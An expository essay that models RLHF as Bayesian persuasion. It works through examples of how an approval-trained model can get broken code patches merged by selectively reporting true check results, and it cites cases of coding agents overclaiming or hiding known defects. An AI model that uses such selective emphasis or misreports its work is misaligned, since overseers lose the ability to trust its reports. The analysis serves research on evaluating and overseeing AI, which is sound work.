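# Training AI on human approval as learned information design

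## A trained model as a sender of signals

Companies that build language models train them partly on human approval. People, or an automated stand-in for people, judge a model's answers, and training makes the approved kind of answer more likely. Information design is a branch of economics that studies how one party can influence another's decision by choosing what information the other gets. It applies to this training whenever the model has more information about the quality of its answer than the judge does, because the judge then relies on what the model writes to decide whether it did well.

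Suppose a coding model writes a patch, a small change to a program, that passes one automated check, A, and fails another, B. The model truthfully reports to the developer, "The patch passes check A", but doesn't mention check B. The developer, who has run neither check, merges the patch. A similar case appears in *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception in AI agents. A coding agent reported that all tests were passing, which was true of the tests it could see, but left out a defect it had already identified. The task was designed to induce such behaviour, so it shows only that the case is possible.

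The *state* is the fact that matters to the decision and about which the model has better information than its reader. Here, it is whether the patch works. The *evaluator* reads the message and decides. Here that is the developer, but elsewhere it may be a paid rater, an ordinary user or a second model that scores answers. A *signaling policy* is the rule, possibly random, that maps the model's information to messages. It covers all the reports the model would write, so a single report does not reveal it. The evaluator's probability for the state is the *prior* before reading the message and the *posterior* afterward.

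Some numbers make this concrete. Suppose that of every 100 patches 40 work and 60 are broken. Working patches pass both checks. Broken patches all fail B, but half of them pass A. The model's policy is to report the result of A and never to mention B, and the developer knows all of this. Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

P(works | "passes A") = P("passes A" | works) × P(works) ÷ P("passes A")

The denominator is the total probability of the message "passes A". Working patches contribute 1 × 0.40 and broken ones contribute 0.50 × 0.60, for a total of 0.70. The posterior is therefore 0.40 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.57. Out of 100 patches, 70 are reported as "passes A", and 40 of those work.

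The evaluator approves once her posterior reaches the *approval threshold*, which equals the loss from a bad merge divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from a good one. If the loss and gain are equal, the threshold is one half, so the developer would reject every patch at her prior of 0.40 but merges after "passes A" raises her posterior to 0.57. Out of 100 patches she merges 70, of which 30 are broken. If the model reported both checks, she would merge only the 40 that work. A model that gets one point per merge therefore gains 30 extra points by omitting B, without making any false statement. The developer still does better than she would with no reports, since she merges 40 good patches and 30 bad ones instead of none, so she has a reason to keep reading them.

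The 0.57 is right only for that policy. Suppose instead that the model reports every check the patch passed and omits every failure. Working patches now produce "passes A and B", so "passes A" can come only from a broken patch, and a developer who knows the policy should put the probability that the patch works at zero. Economists' models usually assume this *correct updating*, which means applying Bayes' rule with knowledge of the policy that produced the message. A *naive reader*, who treats the reported facts as if nobody had selected them, still arrives at 0.57 and merges the patch. The developer can't tell from the words "passes A" alone which probability is right.

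### How approval training works

*Approval training*, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is reinforcement learning whose reward is human approval or a trained model's prediction of it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers start with a model that only continues text and fine-tune it on example answers until it responds to questions. The process then runs as follows.

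1. The model writes several answers to each of many prompts.
2. People compare the answers and mark which they prefer.
3. Developers fit a reward model, usually a modified copy of the starting model, that gives each answer a score. They adjust it until the gap between two scores predicts which answer people chose. In the common version, the predicted chance that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores.
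4. The model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of the kind that scored well.

Left alone, the last step can push a model into odd corners where the reward model gives high scores to poor answers. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and the quantity they maximize is

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

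The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how differently two models spread probability over possible answers. A smaller β lets training move the model further from its starting point to increase reward. *Optimization pressure* is the general term for how far training may move a model from its starting behaviour towards higher reward.

Reinforcement learning uses "policy" to mean the rule by which a model picks its output. For the reader of that output, the rule is also a signaling policy. Judges in step 2 see the answer but often not the state, and nothing in steps 3 and 4 corrects for this. A reward model fitted to developers who merged after reading "passes A" will give higher scores to answers that say "passes A".

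As Lambert explains, training recipes now combine RLHF with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can verify, such as mathematics problems. If the training program ran check B itself and rewarded only a pass, the wording of the report would not affect that part of the reward. The worry about persuasion applies to whatever share of the reward depends on how somebody reads what the model wrote.

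*Persuasion training* directly rewards a model for changing a reader's belief or decision. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, gave a sender model the true state, the reader's prior and both sides' payoffs. The sender wrote a message, a second model with fixed weights chose an action in response, and the reward was the sender's payoff from that action minus a benchmark computed from the prior. In the main experiment of Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, the sender played a prosecutor, and the reward was the rise in a simulated juror's probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The reward did not depend on whether the defendant was guilty. In approval training, doing the work well also raises approval, so persuasion training is useful as an extreme case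 but gives a poor estimate of what ordinary training does.

### Choosing what someone gets to know

In *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, Kamenica (2019) sorts ways of influencing behaviour by what they change. One way is to change a person's incentives, for example by paying the developer for each merge. Another is to make an action easier, as a one-click merge button does. A third is to change what the person knows while leaving her payoffs and options alone. Information design is the study of this third way.

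One of Kamenica's examples is a school that issues only coarse grades, which may improve its students' job outcomes. Employers know how the school assigns grades and reason about them properly, yet the policy still changes whom they hire. In another example, a prosecutor decides which forensic tests to order, knowing that the judge will see the results. This sort of influence does not require a gullible audience. The developer above knew that reports never mentioned B and updated correctly, but she still merged 30 broken patches. The standard model, which Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011, adds *commitment*, the assumption that the sender fixes the signaling policy before learning the state and does not change it afterwards.

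Economists have applied the idea to language models. Li and Lin (2025), in *Learning to Design Information*, use the example of a platform that charges by the amount of text it processes, has an internal estimate of whether it can handle a request, and decides what to tell the customer about whether to go ahead. The platform has an obvious commercial motive, but a trained model could end up with a similar policy without having any motive.

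### The thesis

The claim has three parts, each of which can fail separately. First, a model's reward depends on the state of the world only through the evaluator's decision. Second, training makes the messages that moved the evaluator toward approval more frequent. Third, the resulting policy can resemble one a skilled information designer would have chosen, even if every sentence the model produces is true and the model doesn't intend to persuade anyone.

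*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves, under idealized conditions, that when evaluators see only part of what happened, RLHF ranks highest the policy whose visible record looks best to them, which need not be the policy that performs best. In the paper's example, an assistant installs software and can send error messages where the user will not see them. If the user reads a clean log optimistically, hiding the errors gets a higher reward than leaving them visible. The theorem assumes unlimited comparison data and identifies the policy with the highest reward, but it doesn't establish whether a real training run will find that policy.

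This kind of selection doesn't require the model to plan. If a few sampled reports happen to leave out a failed check, and evaluators approve of them more often, the update makes such reports more common, whatever produced the first ones. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a similar pattern in practice. It reports that Anthropic's models often oversold their work and failed to mention problems on hard-to-check tasks, but were not seen to lie in a clear and obviously intentional way. The essay mainly blames how developers grade such tasks during reinforcement learning, and doubts that coherent hidden goals are involved. Its evidence is mostly one heavy user's experience with two models on unusually difficult work, so it is more an illustration of the thesis than a test of it. Shin's *The Compliance Gap* (2026) argues that a gap between a model's promises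 and its actions is inevitable when reinforcement learning rewards text without observing behaviour. That claim is stronger than the thesis, which requires only that such a gap can arise.

In a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong titled *Bayesian Persuasion?*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli asked whether the Kamenica–Gentzkow model could help in thinking about persuasive AI. Eric Neyman replied that it might be the wrong framework, because people choose the AI's reward and can penalize it heavily for withholding information. Neyman thought the harder problem was getting the AI to tell the truth, which the framework assumes it does.

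The penalty works when someone can tell that information is missing. A developer who knows that check B ran can demand its result, so information design adds little in that case. Approval training runs into problems when the evaluator does not know what to ask for. As Neyman also points out, nothing in the reward requires a trained model to be truthful, and in the experiments of Wei and colleagues, persuasion training sharply increased fabrication. Training may produce a model that selects which true information to report or one that lies, depending largely on how often evaluators catch false sentences compared with missing ones.

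### False, misleading and merely persuasive

A *false statement* contradicts the facts, as "The patch passes check B" does when the patch fails that check. False statements often appear alongside true ones. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done", although it had pushed to the wrong branch and had not made the requested delivery.

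A *misleading true statement* contains nothing false, but it moves a reader who takes it at face value away from what the model's own information supports. When check B has failed, the chance that the patch works is zero given the model's information, but the statement "Passes check A" raises the developer's estimate from 0.40 to 0.57.

A *persuasive informative statement* also changes the decision, but it moves belief the way the full information would. "Passes A and B, logs attached" raises the developer's belief from 0.40 to certainty, and she should update that far.

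None of these definitions includes intent, which is hard to establish for a person and harder for a model. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) also leave it out in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. When an agent has skipped some of the files it was asked to review, they compare its report with the log of its actions and record whether the agent admitted the gap, left it unmentioned or claimed a complete review. They call a report "misleading" in either of the last two cases.

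Anthropic's published guidance for its Claude models does define deception by what the speaker attempts, but it draws the boundary in much the same place. The guidance rules out creating false impressions through "technically true statements" or selective emphasis, and permits changing people's minds with evidence and sound argument. It gives the model only a weak duty to volunteer information. A weak duty seems right because every report omits nearly everything. For example, leaving out a check on code formatting doesn't mislead anyone about whether the patch works.

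Suppose again that reports never mention B and the developer knows it. Her 0.57 confidence that the patch works is then calibrated, since 57% of the patches with that report do work. But for each of the 30 broken ones, the report made her more confident that the patch worked. Individual messages can therefore mislead even when the policy gives the reader accurate beliefs on average. An auditor could check whether every sentence is true and whether the developer's confidence matches outcomes, and find nothing wrong.

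A policy that avoids false statements can still influence a decision in three main ways. *Selective emphasis* means reporting true facts that favour approval and omitting or playing down the others. *Coarsening* means using one true but vague message for states that a more precise message would distinguish. *Framing* means choosing wording that changes the decision without changing the facts conveyed. *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) uses "framing" more broadly, for any message that shifts belief in a way that may depart from Bayes' rule.

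## The most persuasive policy when the evaluator reasons correctly

In the earlier coding example, the model got 70 of every 100 patches merged by reporting check A and never mentioning check B. With an approval threshold of one half, it could have gotten 80 merged by reporting a laxer check that all 40 working patches and two thirds of the 60 broken ones pass. No policy gets more than 80 merges from a developer who updates correctly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how to find this maximum for any prior and any payoffs.

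In their own example, a prosecutor chooses the forensic tests and wants a conviction whatever the truth. 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The code example uses the same numbers from here on, so 30 of every 100 patches work and 70 are broken. The stakes are equal, as before, so the developer's approval threshold is still 0.5.

### The order of moves

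The sender and the evaluator start from the same prior. Kamenica sets out the timing in six steps, which in the terms used here are:

1. The sender picks a signaling policy.
2. The evaluator learns which policy it is.
3. Chance draws the state from the prior.
4. The policy turns the state into a message, possibly at random.
5. The evaluator reads the message.
6. She updates by Bayes' rule and takes the action that is best for her. If two actions are equally good, she takes the one the sender prefers.

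Commitment rules out a return to step 1 after step 3. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that American law comes close to imposing this commitment on prosecutors, who must disclose evidence that favours the accused and will disclose the rest voluntarily.

Commitment is a strong assumption, but less strong than it looks. The sender doesn't have to know the state. *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who doesn't know whether a patient is ill but can choose a test whose result depends on it. The sender can also withhold results, provided the evaluator knows which test it ran and can verify whatever it does report. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this version has the same outcomes, and that a sender with commitment gains at least as much as in any other communication game with the same payoffs. The maximum under commitment is therefore still an upper bound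 when commitment fails, as long as the evaluator updates correctly. The next section covers how far either assumption holds in training.

### Which beliefs a policy can produce

When an evaluator updates correctly, her posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, average to her prior. This property is called *Bayes plausibility*. It implies that if some messages raise her probability that a patch works, others must lower it. In the earlier example, "passes A" occurred 70% of the time and gave a posterior of 4/7, while "fails A" occurred 30% of the time and gave a posterior of zero. The average is 0.70 × 4/7 + 0.30 × 0 = 0.40, which is the prior.

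Kamenica and Gentzkow show that Bayes' rule imposes no other restriction. For any collection of posteriors that averages to the prior, some signaling policy produces it, and a formula gives the policy:

P(message | state) = (posterior for that state after the message) × P(message) ÷ (prior for that state)

The sender can therefore choose beliefs first and work out the messages afterwards. A model that earns one point per merge gains nothing by raising the developer's posterior from 0.5 to 0.9, since she merges at both, so any confidence above 0.5 is wasted. A posterior of 0.2 also wastes working patches that could have supported another merge, because she rejects at 0.2 just as she does at zero. The best plan gives her a posterior of exactly 0.5 as often as possible and zero the rest of the time. If her posterior is 0.5 with probability q, Bayes plausibility requires 0.5 × q = 0.30, so q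 = 0.60.

The formula then gives the probability of sending the message that leads to a merge, which is 0.5 × 0.60 ÷ 0.30 = 1 for working patches and 0.5 × 0.60 ÷ 0.70 = 3/7 for broken ones.

A second route reaches the same answer without mentioning beliefs. Every message leads the developer to merge or to reject, so nothing changes if the sender replaces all the messages that lead to a merge with the single recommendation "merge", and the others with "reject". She must still want to follow the advice. Bergemann and Morris call a policy obedient if, after each recommendation, the evaluator expects to do at least as well by following it as by taking any other action. Let g be the share of working patches that the model recommends merging and b the share of broken ones. With equal stakes, the obedience constraint for "merge" is

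0.30 × g − 0.70 × b ≥ 0

The corresponding constraint for "reject" holds whenever this one does. The sender maximizes its total merges, 0.30 × g + 0.70 × b, subject to the constraint. Raising g adds merges and loosens the constraint, so g = 1, and b can then rise to 3/7. The objective and the constraints are linear, so a computer can solve much larger versions of the problem. The constraints don't depend on the sender's payoff, so an analyst who doesn't know the sender's goal can still map every outcome the sender could bring about.

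### The coding case

For every 100 patches, three policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Working patches merged | Broken patches merged | Total merges | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Reveal whether each patch works | 30 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Most persuasive policy | 30 | 30 | 60 | 70 |

Under this policy, the model can recommend a patch it knows to be broken without saying anything false. Suppose that check A passes every working patch and 3/7 of the broken ones, and that the model always reports the result of A and nothing else. Out of 100 patches, 60 get the report "passes A", and 30 of those work. The other 40 get "fails A", and all of them are broken. The developer sees only true statements and knows exactly how the model selects them, but still merges 60 patches, twice as many as actually work.

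The model persuades the developer only through its choice of check. With a stricter check that every broken patch fails, the total would fall back to 30 merges. With a slightly laxer one that half of the broken patches pass, "passes A" would cover 30 working and 35 broken patches, the posterior would be 0.46, and the developer would merge nothing. The assumption about ties hardly matters. If 42% of broken patches pass, the posterior is 0.505, so the developer strictly prefers merging, and the model loses less than one merge per 100 patches.

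As in the earlier example, the evaluator's beliefs are right on average. Yet she decides correctly in 70 cases out of 100 and merges a broken patch in the other 30, which is no better than if she had rejected every patch unread. Two properties of the policy explain this, and Kamenica and Gentzkow show that both hold well beyond the example. First, when the evaluator takes the action the sender likes least, she is certain that it is correct. Here, "fails A" only confirms the rejection she would have made anyway. Second, when she takes the action the sender wants, she is typically indifferent between it and another. Here, "passes A" makes merging worth no more to her than rejecting, so the information benefits only the model.

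Being left indifferent also means a little more information would help her. Suppose she can run a weak check of her own on the 60 patches marked "passes A", and all 30 working patches pass it, but so do 27 of the 30 broken ones. By rejecting the three that fail, she avoids three bad merges without losing any good ones.

### Reading the maximum off a graph

Kamenica and Gentzkow also give a geometric solution, which plots the sender's payoff against the evaluator's posterior. For a model rewarded for merges, the payoff is 0 at every posterior below 0.5 and 1 at every posterior from 0.5 up. A policy that leads to two posteriors earns a weighted average of their payoffs, which equals the height, at the prior, of the line joining those two points on the graph. The line from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1) has height 0.6 at a prior of 0.3, and no other line between two points on the graph is higher there.

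Repeating this for every prior traces out the *concave closure* of the payoff, which is the lowest concave curve that never falls below the graph, like a string pulled tight over the top. Here it equals twice the prior up to a prior of 0.5, and 1 from there on. Its height at the prior is the best payoff that any policy can earn. The original graph shows the sender's payoff from saying nothing, so the gap between the two is the gain from persuasion. Kamenica traces the method to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, who developed it in the 1960s while advising the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The worry was that America's conduct in repeated negotiations might reveal facts about its arsenal.

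The best policy depends on the shape of the graph. Silence is optimal if the payoff is concave in the evaluator's belief, and full disclosure is optimal if it is convex. Tadepalli presented this contrast as the model's main result when asking about its use for AI. With a yes-or-no evaluator, the payoff is neither concave nor convex because her decision jumps at a threshold, and that jump makes partial disclosure worthwhile. If a rater instead gave each patch a score equal to her probability that it works, and the model's reward were the average score, the graph would be a straight line. By Bayes plausibility, the average would be 0.30 whatever the model reported, so the model would gain nothing by selecting facts.

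The gain also disappears when the prior is already at or above the threshold. If 60 of every 100 patches worked, the developer would merge all of them unread. The model would get 100 merges by saying nothing and only 60 by disclosing everything. A model with a good record therefore has a reason to say less, even though its reports could still save her from 40 bad merges.

### The cap on approval

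For approve-or-reject decisions, a short argument gives the maximum without any graph. Let p be the prior, t the approval threshold and a the share of all cases that the evaluator approves. She approves only at posteriors of t or more, and her posteriors match the real frequencies, so at least a share t of the approved cases are good. Good approved cases therefore make up at least t × a of the total. They can't make up more than p, because there are no more good cases than that. Hence t × a ≤ p, and

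approval rate ≤ p ÷ t

with an upper limit of 1 when p exceeds t. To reach the cap, a policy recommends every good case and recommends bad ones at the rate

p × (1 − t) ÷ (t × (1 − p))

With 30% of patches working, three thresholds give these results.

| Approval threshold | Highest approval rate | Share of broken patches recommended | Broken patches merged per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 3/7 | 30 |
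| 0.75 | 40% | 1/7 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 33% | 1/21 | about 3 |

A more demanding evaluator makes fewer bad merges, but in this model she still gains nothing from the reports. A threshold of 0.75 means that a bad merge harms her three times as much as a good one benefits her. Under the most persuasive policy she merges 30 working patches and 10 broken ones, so her net gain is 30 × 1 − 10 × 3 = 0, the same as if she ignored the reports. Yet she is right in 90 cases out of 100 instead of 70, so someone who measured only her accuracy would conclude that the reports were helping.

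The cap on approvals rises with the share of patches that work. At a threshold of 0.5, one more working patch in every 100 allows two more approvals, whereas under full disclosure it would bring one. Persuasion therefore increases the reward for competence until the prior reaches the threshold, after which further improvement earns no more approval.

The derivation uses only the fact that an evaluator who updates correctly is right as often as she expects to be, so the cap holds even if the sender is uncommitted or free to lie. An evaluator who knows how often the sender lies will discount what it writes. An approval rate above p ÷ t therefore means either that her beliefs don't fit the policy or that someone has misjudged p or t. A later section uses this as a test. Kamenica and Gentzkow draw a similar conclusion about harm. An evaluator who updates correctly never does worse on average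 than if she had ignored the messages, so if persuasion systematically hurts people, limited rationality is probably involved.

### Degrees of quality, unknown thresholds and informed evaluators

Real patches vary in how much they help or harm. *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for any number of states that works like packing a knapsack. The sender first recommends approval in every state where approval benefits the evaluator. It then adds harmful states, mildest first, until the evaluator's expected benefit falls to zero. Suppose that of 100 patches, 30 work and benefit the developer by 1 each, 20 have a minor bug that harms her by 0.5, and 50 have a serious bug that harms her by 1. The working patches provide 30 units of benefit. Including every patch with a minor bug uses up 10 of them, and the remaining 20 offset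 the harm from 20 seriously broken patches, for a total of 70 merges. The message "passes A" now covers three different kinds of patch, which makes this an extreme form of coarsening.

All these calculations assume that the sender knows the threshold, and the example of the slightly laxer check showed how much a wrong guess can hurt the sender. Babichenko and colleagues study how well a sender can do without knowing it. They measure regret, the gap between the sender's approval rate and the rate it would have got if it had known the evaluator's payoffs. If the sender knows only how she ranks the states from worst to best, it can hold the gap to at most 1/e, or about 37 percentage points, however many states there are. It does so by randomizing how many of the lower-quality states it pools with the best ones. If it doesn't know the ranking either, no policy gives a useful guarantee once there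 are many states. Even with the ranking known, a gap of 37 points is large when the maximum approval rate is 60%. The 1/e bound is surprisingly low for a worst-case result, as Babichenko and colleagues say, but it gives little assurance that a sender facing unfamiliar evaluators would come close to that maximum.

Information that the evaluator already has also weakens the sender. *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) gives the example of a regulator who wants a depositor to leave her money in a bank that is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent. Staying gains her 0.9 if the bank is solvent and loses her 1 if it is not. If she has no information of her own, the regulator can get her to stay 90% of the time when the bank is insolvent. This falls to 57% if she has a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and to 33%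 if the signal is right 82.5% of the time. These figures assume that the regulator knows what her signal was, which works in the regulator's favor. A signal too weak to change her decision by itself would leave the figure at 90%.

### Several questions at once

The evaluator gets none of the benefit when she makes a single approve-or-reject decision. Reports usually bear on several decisions, however, and Yachbes and Tardos (2026) examine whether she gets more in that case in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*. In their model, the state is a string of n bits, each 0 or 1. An AI sender sees the whole string and commits to a signaling policy. A human reads the message and guesses every bit. Her payoff is the number of bits she guesses correctly, and the sender's is the number she guesses to be 1, whatever their true values. For example, the bits could represent a batch of n patches,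 with 1 meaning "works", and the human could be a developer who merges each patch that is at least as likely as not to work. The coding case above is this model with one bit.

Let R₀ be the number of bits she expects to get right from the prior alone. Several policies may be equally good for the sender, so Yachbes and Tardos take the one among them that is best for her and call her payoff under it R_max. They prove that

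R_max ≤ (n + R₀) ÷ 2

The messages close at most half of the gap between the evaluator's unaided score and a perfect score. Guessing from the prior gets at least half of the bits right, so her payoff with the messages is at most 3/2 of her payoff without them.

The proof first shows that the sender's payoff can rise past a certain point only if the evaluator's accuracy falls. Suppose each bit earns one point if she guesses it correctly and another if she guesses "1". The total is at most 2 when the true bit is 1 and at most 1 when it is 0. Over the whole string, then, her expected number of correct guesses plus the sender's expected payoff cannot exceed n plus the expected number of true 1s.

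A simple policy shows that the sender can always gain a good deal. The sender draws a second, decoy string from the prior and announces both strings without revealing which is real. The evaluator considers the two equally likely to be real, so she is willing to guess 1 wherever at least one of them has a 1. If a bit is 1 with probability 0.3, she guesses 1 with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, compared with 0.30 under full disclosure and the cap of 0.60 derived earlier. The decoy policy always gets at least halfway from full disclosure to the cap. An optimal policy gives the sender at least as much as the decoy policy does, and subtracting that amount from the total available to the two of them leaves the evaluator with at most (n + R₀) ÷ 2.

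Despite the word "guarantees" in the title, the theorem only limits how much the messages can help the evaluator and does not ensure that they help her at all. If she can get half of the bits right from the prior alone, a sender that optimizes fully against her will leave her with at most three quarters right, while full disclosure would let her get all of them right.

When the bits are independent under the prior, the evaluator gains nothing, because the sender can treat each patch separately, recommend the broken ones at the 3/7 rate or its equivalent, and reach the cap on every patch. If every string has at least 90% of the probability it would have under independence, the evaluator gains at most 0.1n correct guesses.

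The evaluator can gain only when the bits are statistically dependent, because advice about one patch may then reveal something about another and make pooling less effective. The largest gain that Yachbes and Tardos show comes from an example with six bits and only six possible strings, with probabilities between 10% and 30%. She expects 3.1 correct guesses from the prior alone and 3.9 under the best of the sender's optimal policies, a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26. One message in that policy pools the strings 100101 and 100110. It leads her to guess 1 for both of the last two bits, one of them wrongly, but it also reveals the first four bits exactly, since the two strings agree there. Applying the cap to each bit separately would allow the sender 5.8 guesses of 1. The dependence between bits limits the sender to 5, a loss of 0.8 that equals the evaluator's gain.

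Links between the bits do not guarantee a gain. If ten patches always work or fail together, the problem reduces to the single-patch case and she gets nothing. The 3/2 bound may not be tight, since Yachbes and Tardos leave open where the best possible constant lies between 39/31 and 3/2.

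## How far a training loop fits the persuasion model

In the coding case, the most persuasive policy got 60 of every 100 patches merged even though only 30 worked. That figure depends on assumptions about who moves first, what the evaluator knows and what kind of answer she gives. Approval training matches some of these assumptions much better than others.

| Assumption in the model | Counterpart in training | Fit |
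|---|---|---|
| The sender's policy does not change once it learns the state | The weights stay the same while the model writes an answer | Good |
| The sender chooses a policy by how the evaluator will respond to that policy | The optimizer adjusts the weights against the evaluator's current responses | Poor |
| The evaluator knows the policy | A reward model reflects the outputs that developers fitted it to | Poor until it catches up |
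| The evaluator knows the prior | Raters guess how often answers of this kind are good | Varies |
| The evaluator approves or rejects | Users merge or refuse, but raters also grade and compare | Depends on the form of feedback |

### Fixed weights as commitment

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who consults AI systems from several companies. Each company commits to a conversation rule, which specifies how its system continues any conversation. The paper likens this commitment to fixing the weights of one version of a language model and deploying it.

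The comparison works well on the sender's side. A prosecutor who has promised to disclose every test result may be tempted to break that promise after a bad one. A deployed model's weights already determine how likely it is to send each message in each state, and they don't change when the model detects that a patch is broken.

The evaluator is harder to fit to the persuasion model. Collina and colleagues assume that the user knows every company's rule and responds to it as well as possible. Publishing a model's weights would not give an evaluator that knowledge, since nobody can tell from billions of numbers how often the model leaves out a failed check. She would have to estimate the rate from samples.

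Training also chooses the policy differently. The finished model has the sender's commitment, but the process that produces it does not. A sender with commitment recommends only 3/7 of the broken patches because it foresees that the developer would reject everything if it recommended more. An optimizer doesn't anticipate that response. If the evaluator currently merges whenever she reads "passes A", each additional broken patch that gets past check A raises the reward. Training therefore doesn't settle at the 3/7 policy if the evaluator keeps merging by the same rule.

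A model could try to supply the missing knowledge by describing its own policy. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) have language models do this within a single message. In one example, a car seller tells the buyer to assume that if the car is bad, the seller lies about it 80% of the time. In tests on language-model readers, this approach persuaded more often than the alternatives tested. However, nothing forces a model to follow the policy it describes. If a coding model announced the 3/7 policy but recommended every patch, a developer who believed the announcement would give each patch a 0.5 probability of being good and merge all 100.

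### Running extra checks in private

Fixed weights also don't stop a model from running a check several times and reporting the best result, because the fixed policy can include that behavior.

Suppose working patches always pass the check, but broken patches have an intermittent fault and pass each run independently with probability 3/11. If the model runs the check once and reports the result, the posterior probability that a patch works after "passes" is 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.70 × 3/11) = 0.61. Now suppose the model runs the check as often as time allows and shows one passing run if it has one. It has time for one run half the time, two runs a quarter of the time, three runs an eighth of the time, and so on. A broken patch then produces at least one pass with probability 3/7. A developer who knows the model does this, but never sees how many runs there were, lowers her posterior after "passes"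 from 0.61 to exactly 0.5. She merges 60 patches out of 100, as she would under full commitment.

The example adapts one from Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*. Their sender cannot commit. It chooses its tests privately, chance determines how many it can run, and it may disclose any subset of the results but cannot falsify them. They prove that the sender can still get the full payoff it would get with commitment in some equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour. This holds if the sender can always run at least one test and the evaluator has a response that the sender never prefers to those it gets under the optimal policy. A sender that cares only about approval always meets the second condition. The sender makes up for being able to run the test repeatedly by using a stricter one, as in the example, where a single run lets through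 fewer than 3/7 of the broken patches.

In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) reach a less favourable result for the sender. In their model, the sender runs one test publicly, then may privately run more and disclose whichever results it likes. If the evaluator knows the maximum number of extra tests, secrecy makes no difference, because the sender can run that many worthless tests and show her all the results to prove that it is hiding nothing. If she doesn't know the maximum, the outcome depends on whether the sender would want to show more results after carrying out its best policy. When the evaluator can only approve or reject, the sender has nothing more to gain at a posterior of 0.5, because she already approves. The 60% outcome therefore remains possible however uncertain she is about the maximum.

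This changes if the evaluator has a third response. Suppose she rejects a patch when her posterior that it works is below 1/3, approves between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives top marks above 2/3, and the model earns 0, 1 and 1.5 points respectively. If 30% of patches work, a committed model would bring her posterior to exactly 1/3 as often as possible and earn 0.90 points per patch. A model without commitment could then run a decisive check and disclose the result only when the patch works, turning an approval into top marks. An evaluator who expects this lowers her posterior below 1/3 when the model discloses nothing, and she rejects. If the model can run one extra check two thirds of the time and none otherwise, its best equilibrium payoff is 0.75, according to the formula that Dai and colleagues derive. Full disclosure would earn 0.45.

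The two papers differ on cases like this because they restrict the evaluator's beliefs differently. In Arieli and Stewart's equilibrium, the evaluator may believe anything after a disclosure she did not expect. She may even conclude that a patch is broken after seeing proof that it works, and that threat deters the sender from showing more. Dai and colleagues require her beliefs to be consistent with the evidence, which seems closer to how a developer would treat a conclusive test log.

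For approve-or-reject decisions, both papers imply that a sender doesn't need commitment. But they show only that an equilibrium with the full payoff exists. Dai and colleagues also prove that if the evaluator thinks any number of extra tests is possible, another equilibrium exists in which the sender reveals everything, which would mean 30 merges instead of 60. The theory doesn't predict which equilibrium, if either, a training run would approach.

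### Evaluators that fall behind

Both results also assume that the evaluator knows the sender's habits, including how many tests it is likely to run. A reward model's only information about those habits is in its training data, which come from earlier versions of the model being trained.

Suppose the earlier versions of the policy ran the intermittent check once. A patch reported as "passes" then had a 0.61 chance of working, so the reward model learned to approve such patches. Developers freeze the reward model and continue training, and the new policy runs the check ten times and shows a pass if it gets one. About 96% of broken patches now show a pass. Out of 100 patches, the reward model approves 97, of which 30 work. A patch reported as "passes" now has only a 0.31 chance of working, but the reward model still approves it.

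The limit on approval of p ÷ t, the prior divided by the approval threshold, doesn't apply to a frozen evaluator. It assumes that she updates her beliefs correctly, but her approval depends only on the words. The policy with the highest reward sends the available message she approves most in each state. If one message earns approval in every state and the model can always send it, the approval rate is 100%. A model that never lies can send only true messages, so its limit depends on what it can truthfully report about a broken patch. The penalty for drifting from the starting model may stop training before it gets that far, but that penalty doesn't depend on whether the evaluator's beliefs are accurate.

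An overly optimistic prior also loosens the cap, even if the evaluator knows the policy exactly. Suppose 30% of patches work but the developer believes 45% do, perhaps because she has mostly seen the model handle easier tasks. She will accept a "passes" report as long as at most 82% of broken patches get one, since 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.55 × 0.82) is about one half. The model can then get 87 out of 100 patches merged instead of 60.

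Developers often refit the reward model on the policy's new outputs. Whether this restores the cap depends on what the new labels contain. If the raters test the patches themselves, they will find that only 31% of those marked "passes" work, and the next reward model will stop approving that report. If the raters take the reports at face value, the new labels will contain the same mistake, and the evaluator will be frozen for this purpose even if the company refits the reward model every week.

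### When the cap returns

For approve-or-reject decisions, the cap doesn't require Bayes' rule at all. It is enough that the evaluator does at least as well as she would by rejecting everything. To see this, scale the stakes so that a good approval gains her 1 − t and a bad one costs her t, which gives an approval threshold of t. Let a be the share of cases she approves and g the share that are both good and approved. Her average payoff is

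(1 − t) × g − t × (a − g) = g − t × a

Rejecting everything would earn her zero. Let ε be the amount per case by which she falls short of zero, or zero if she doesn't fall short. Then g − t × a ≥ −ε, and since g can't exceed p,

approval rate ≤ (p + ε) ÷ t

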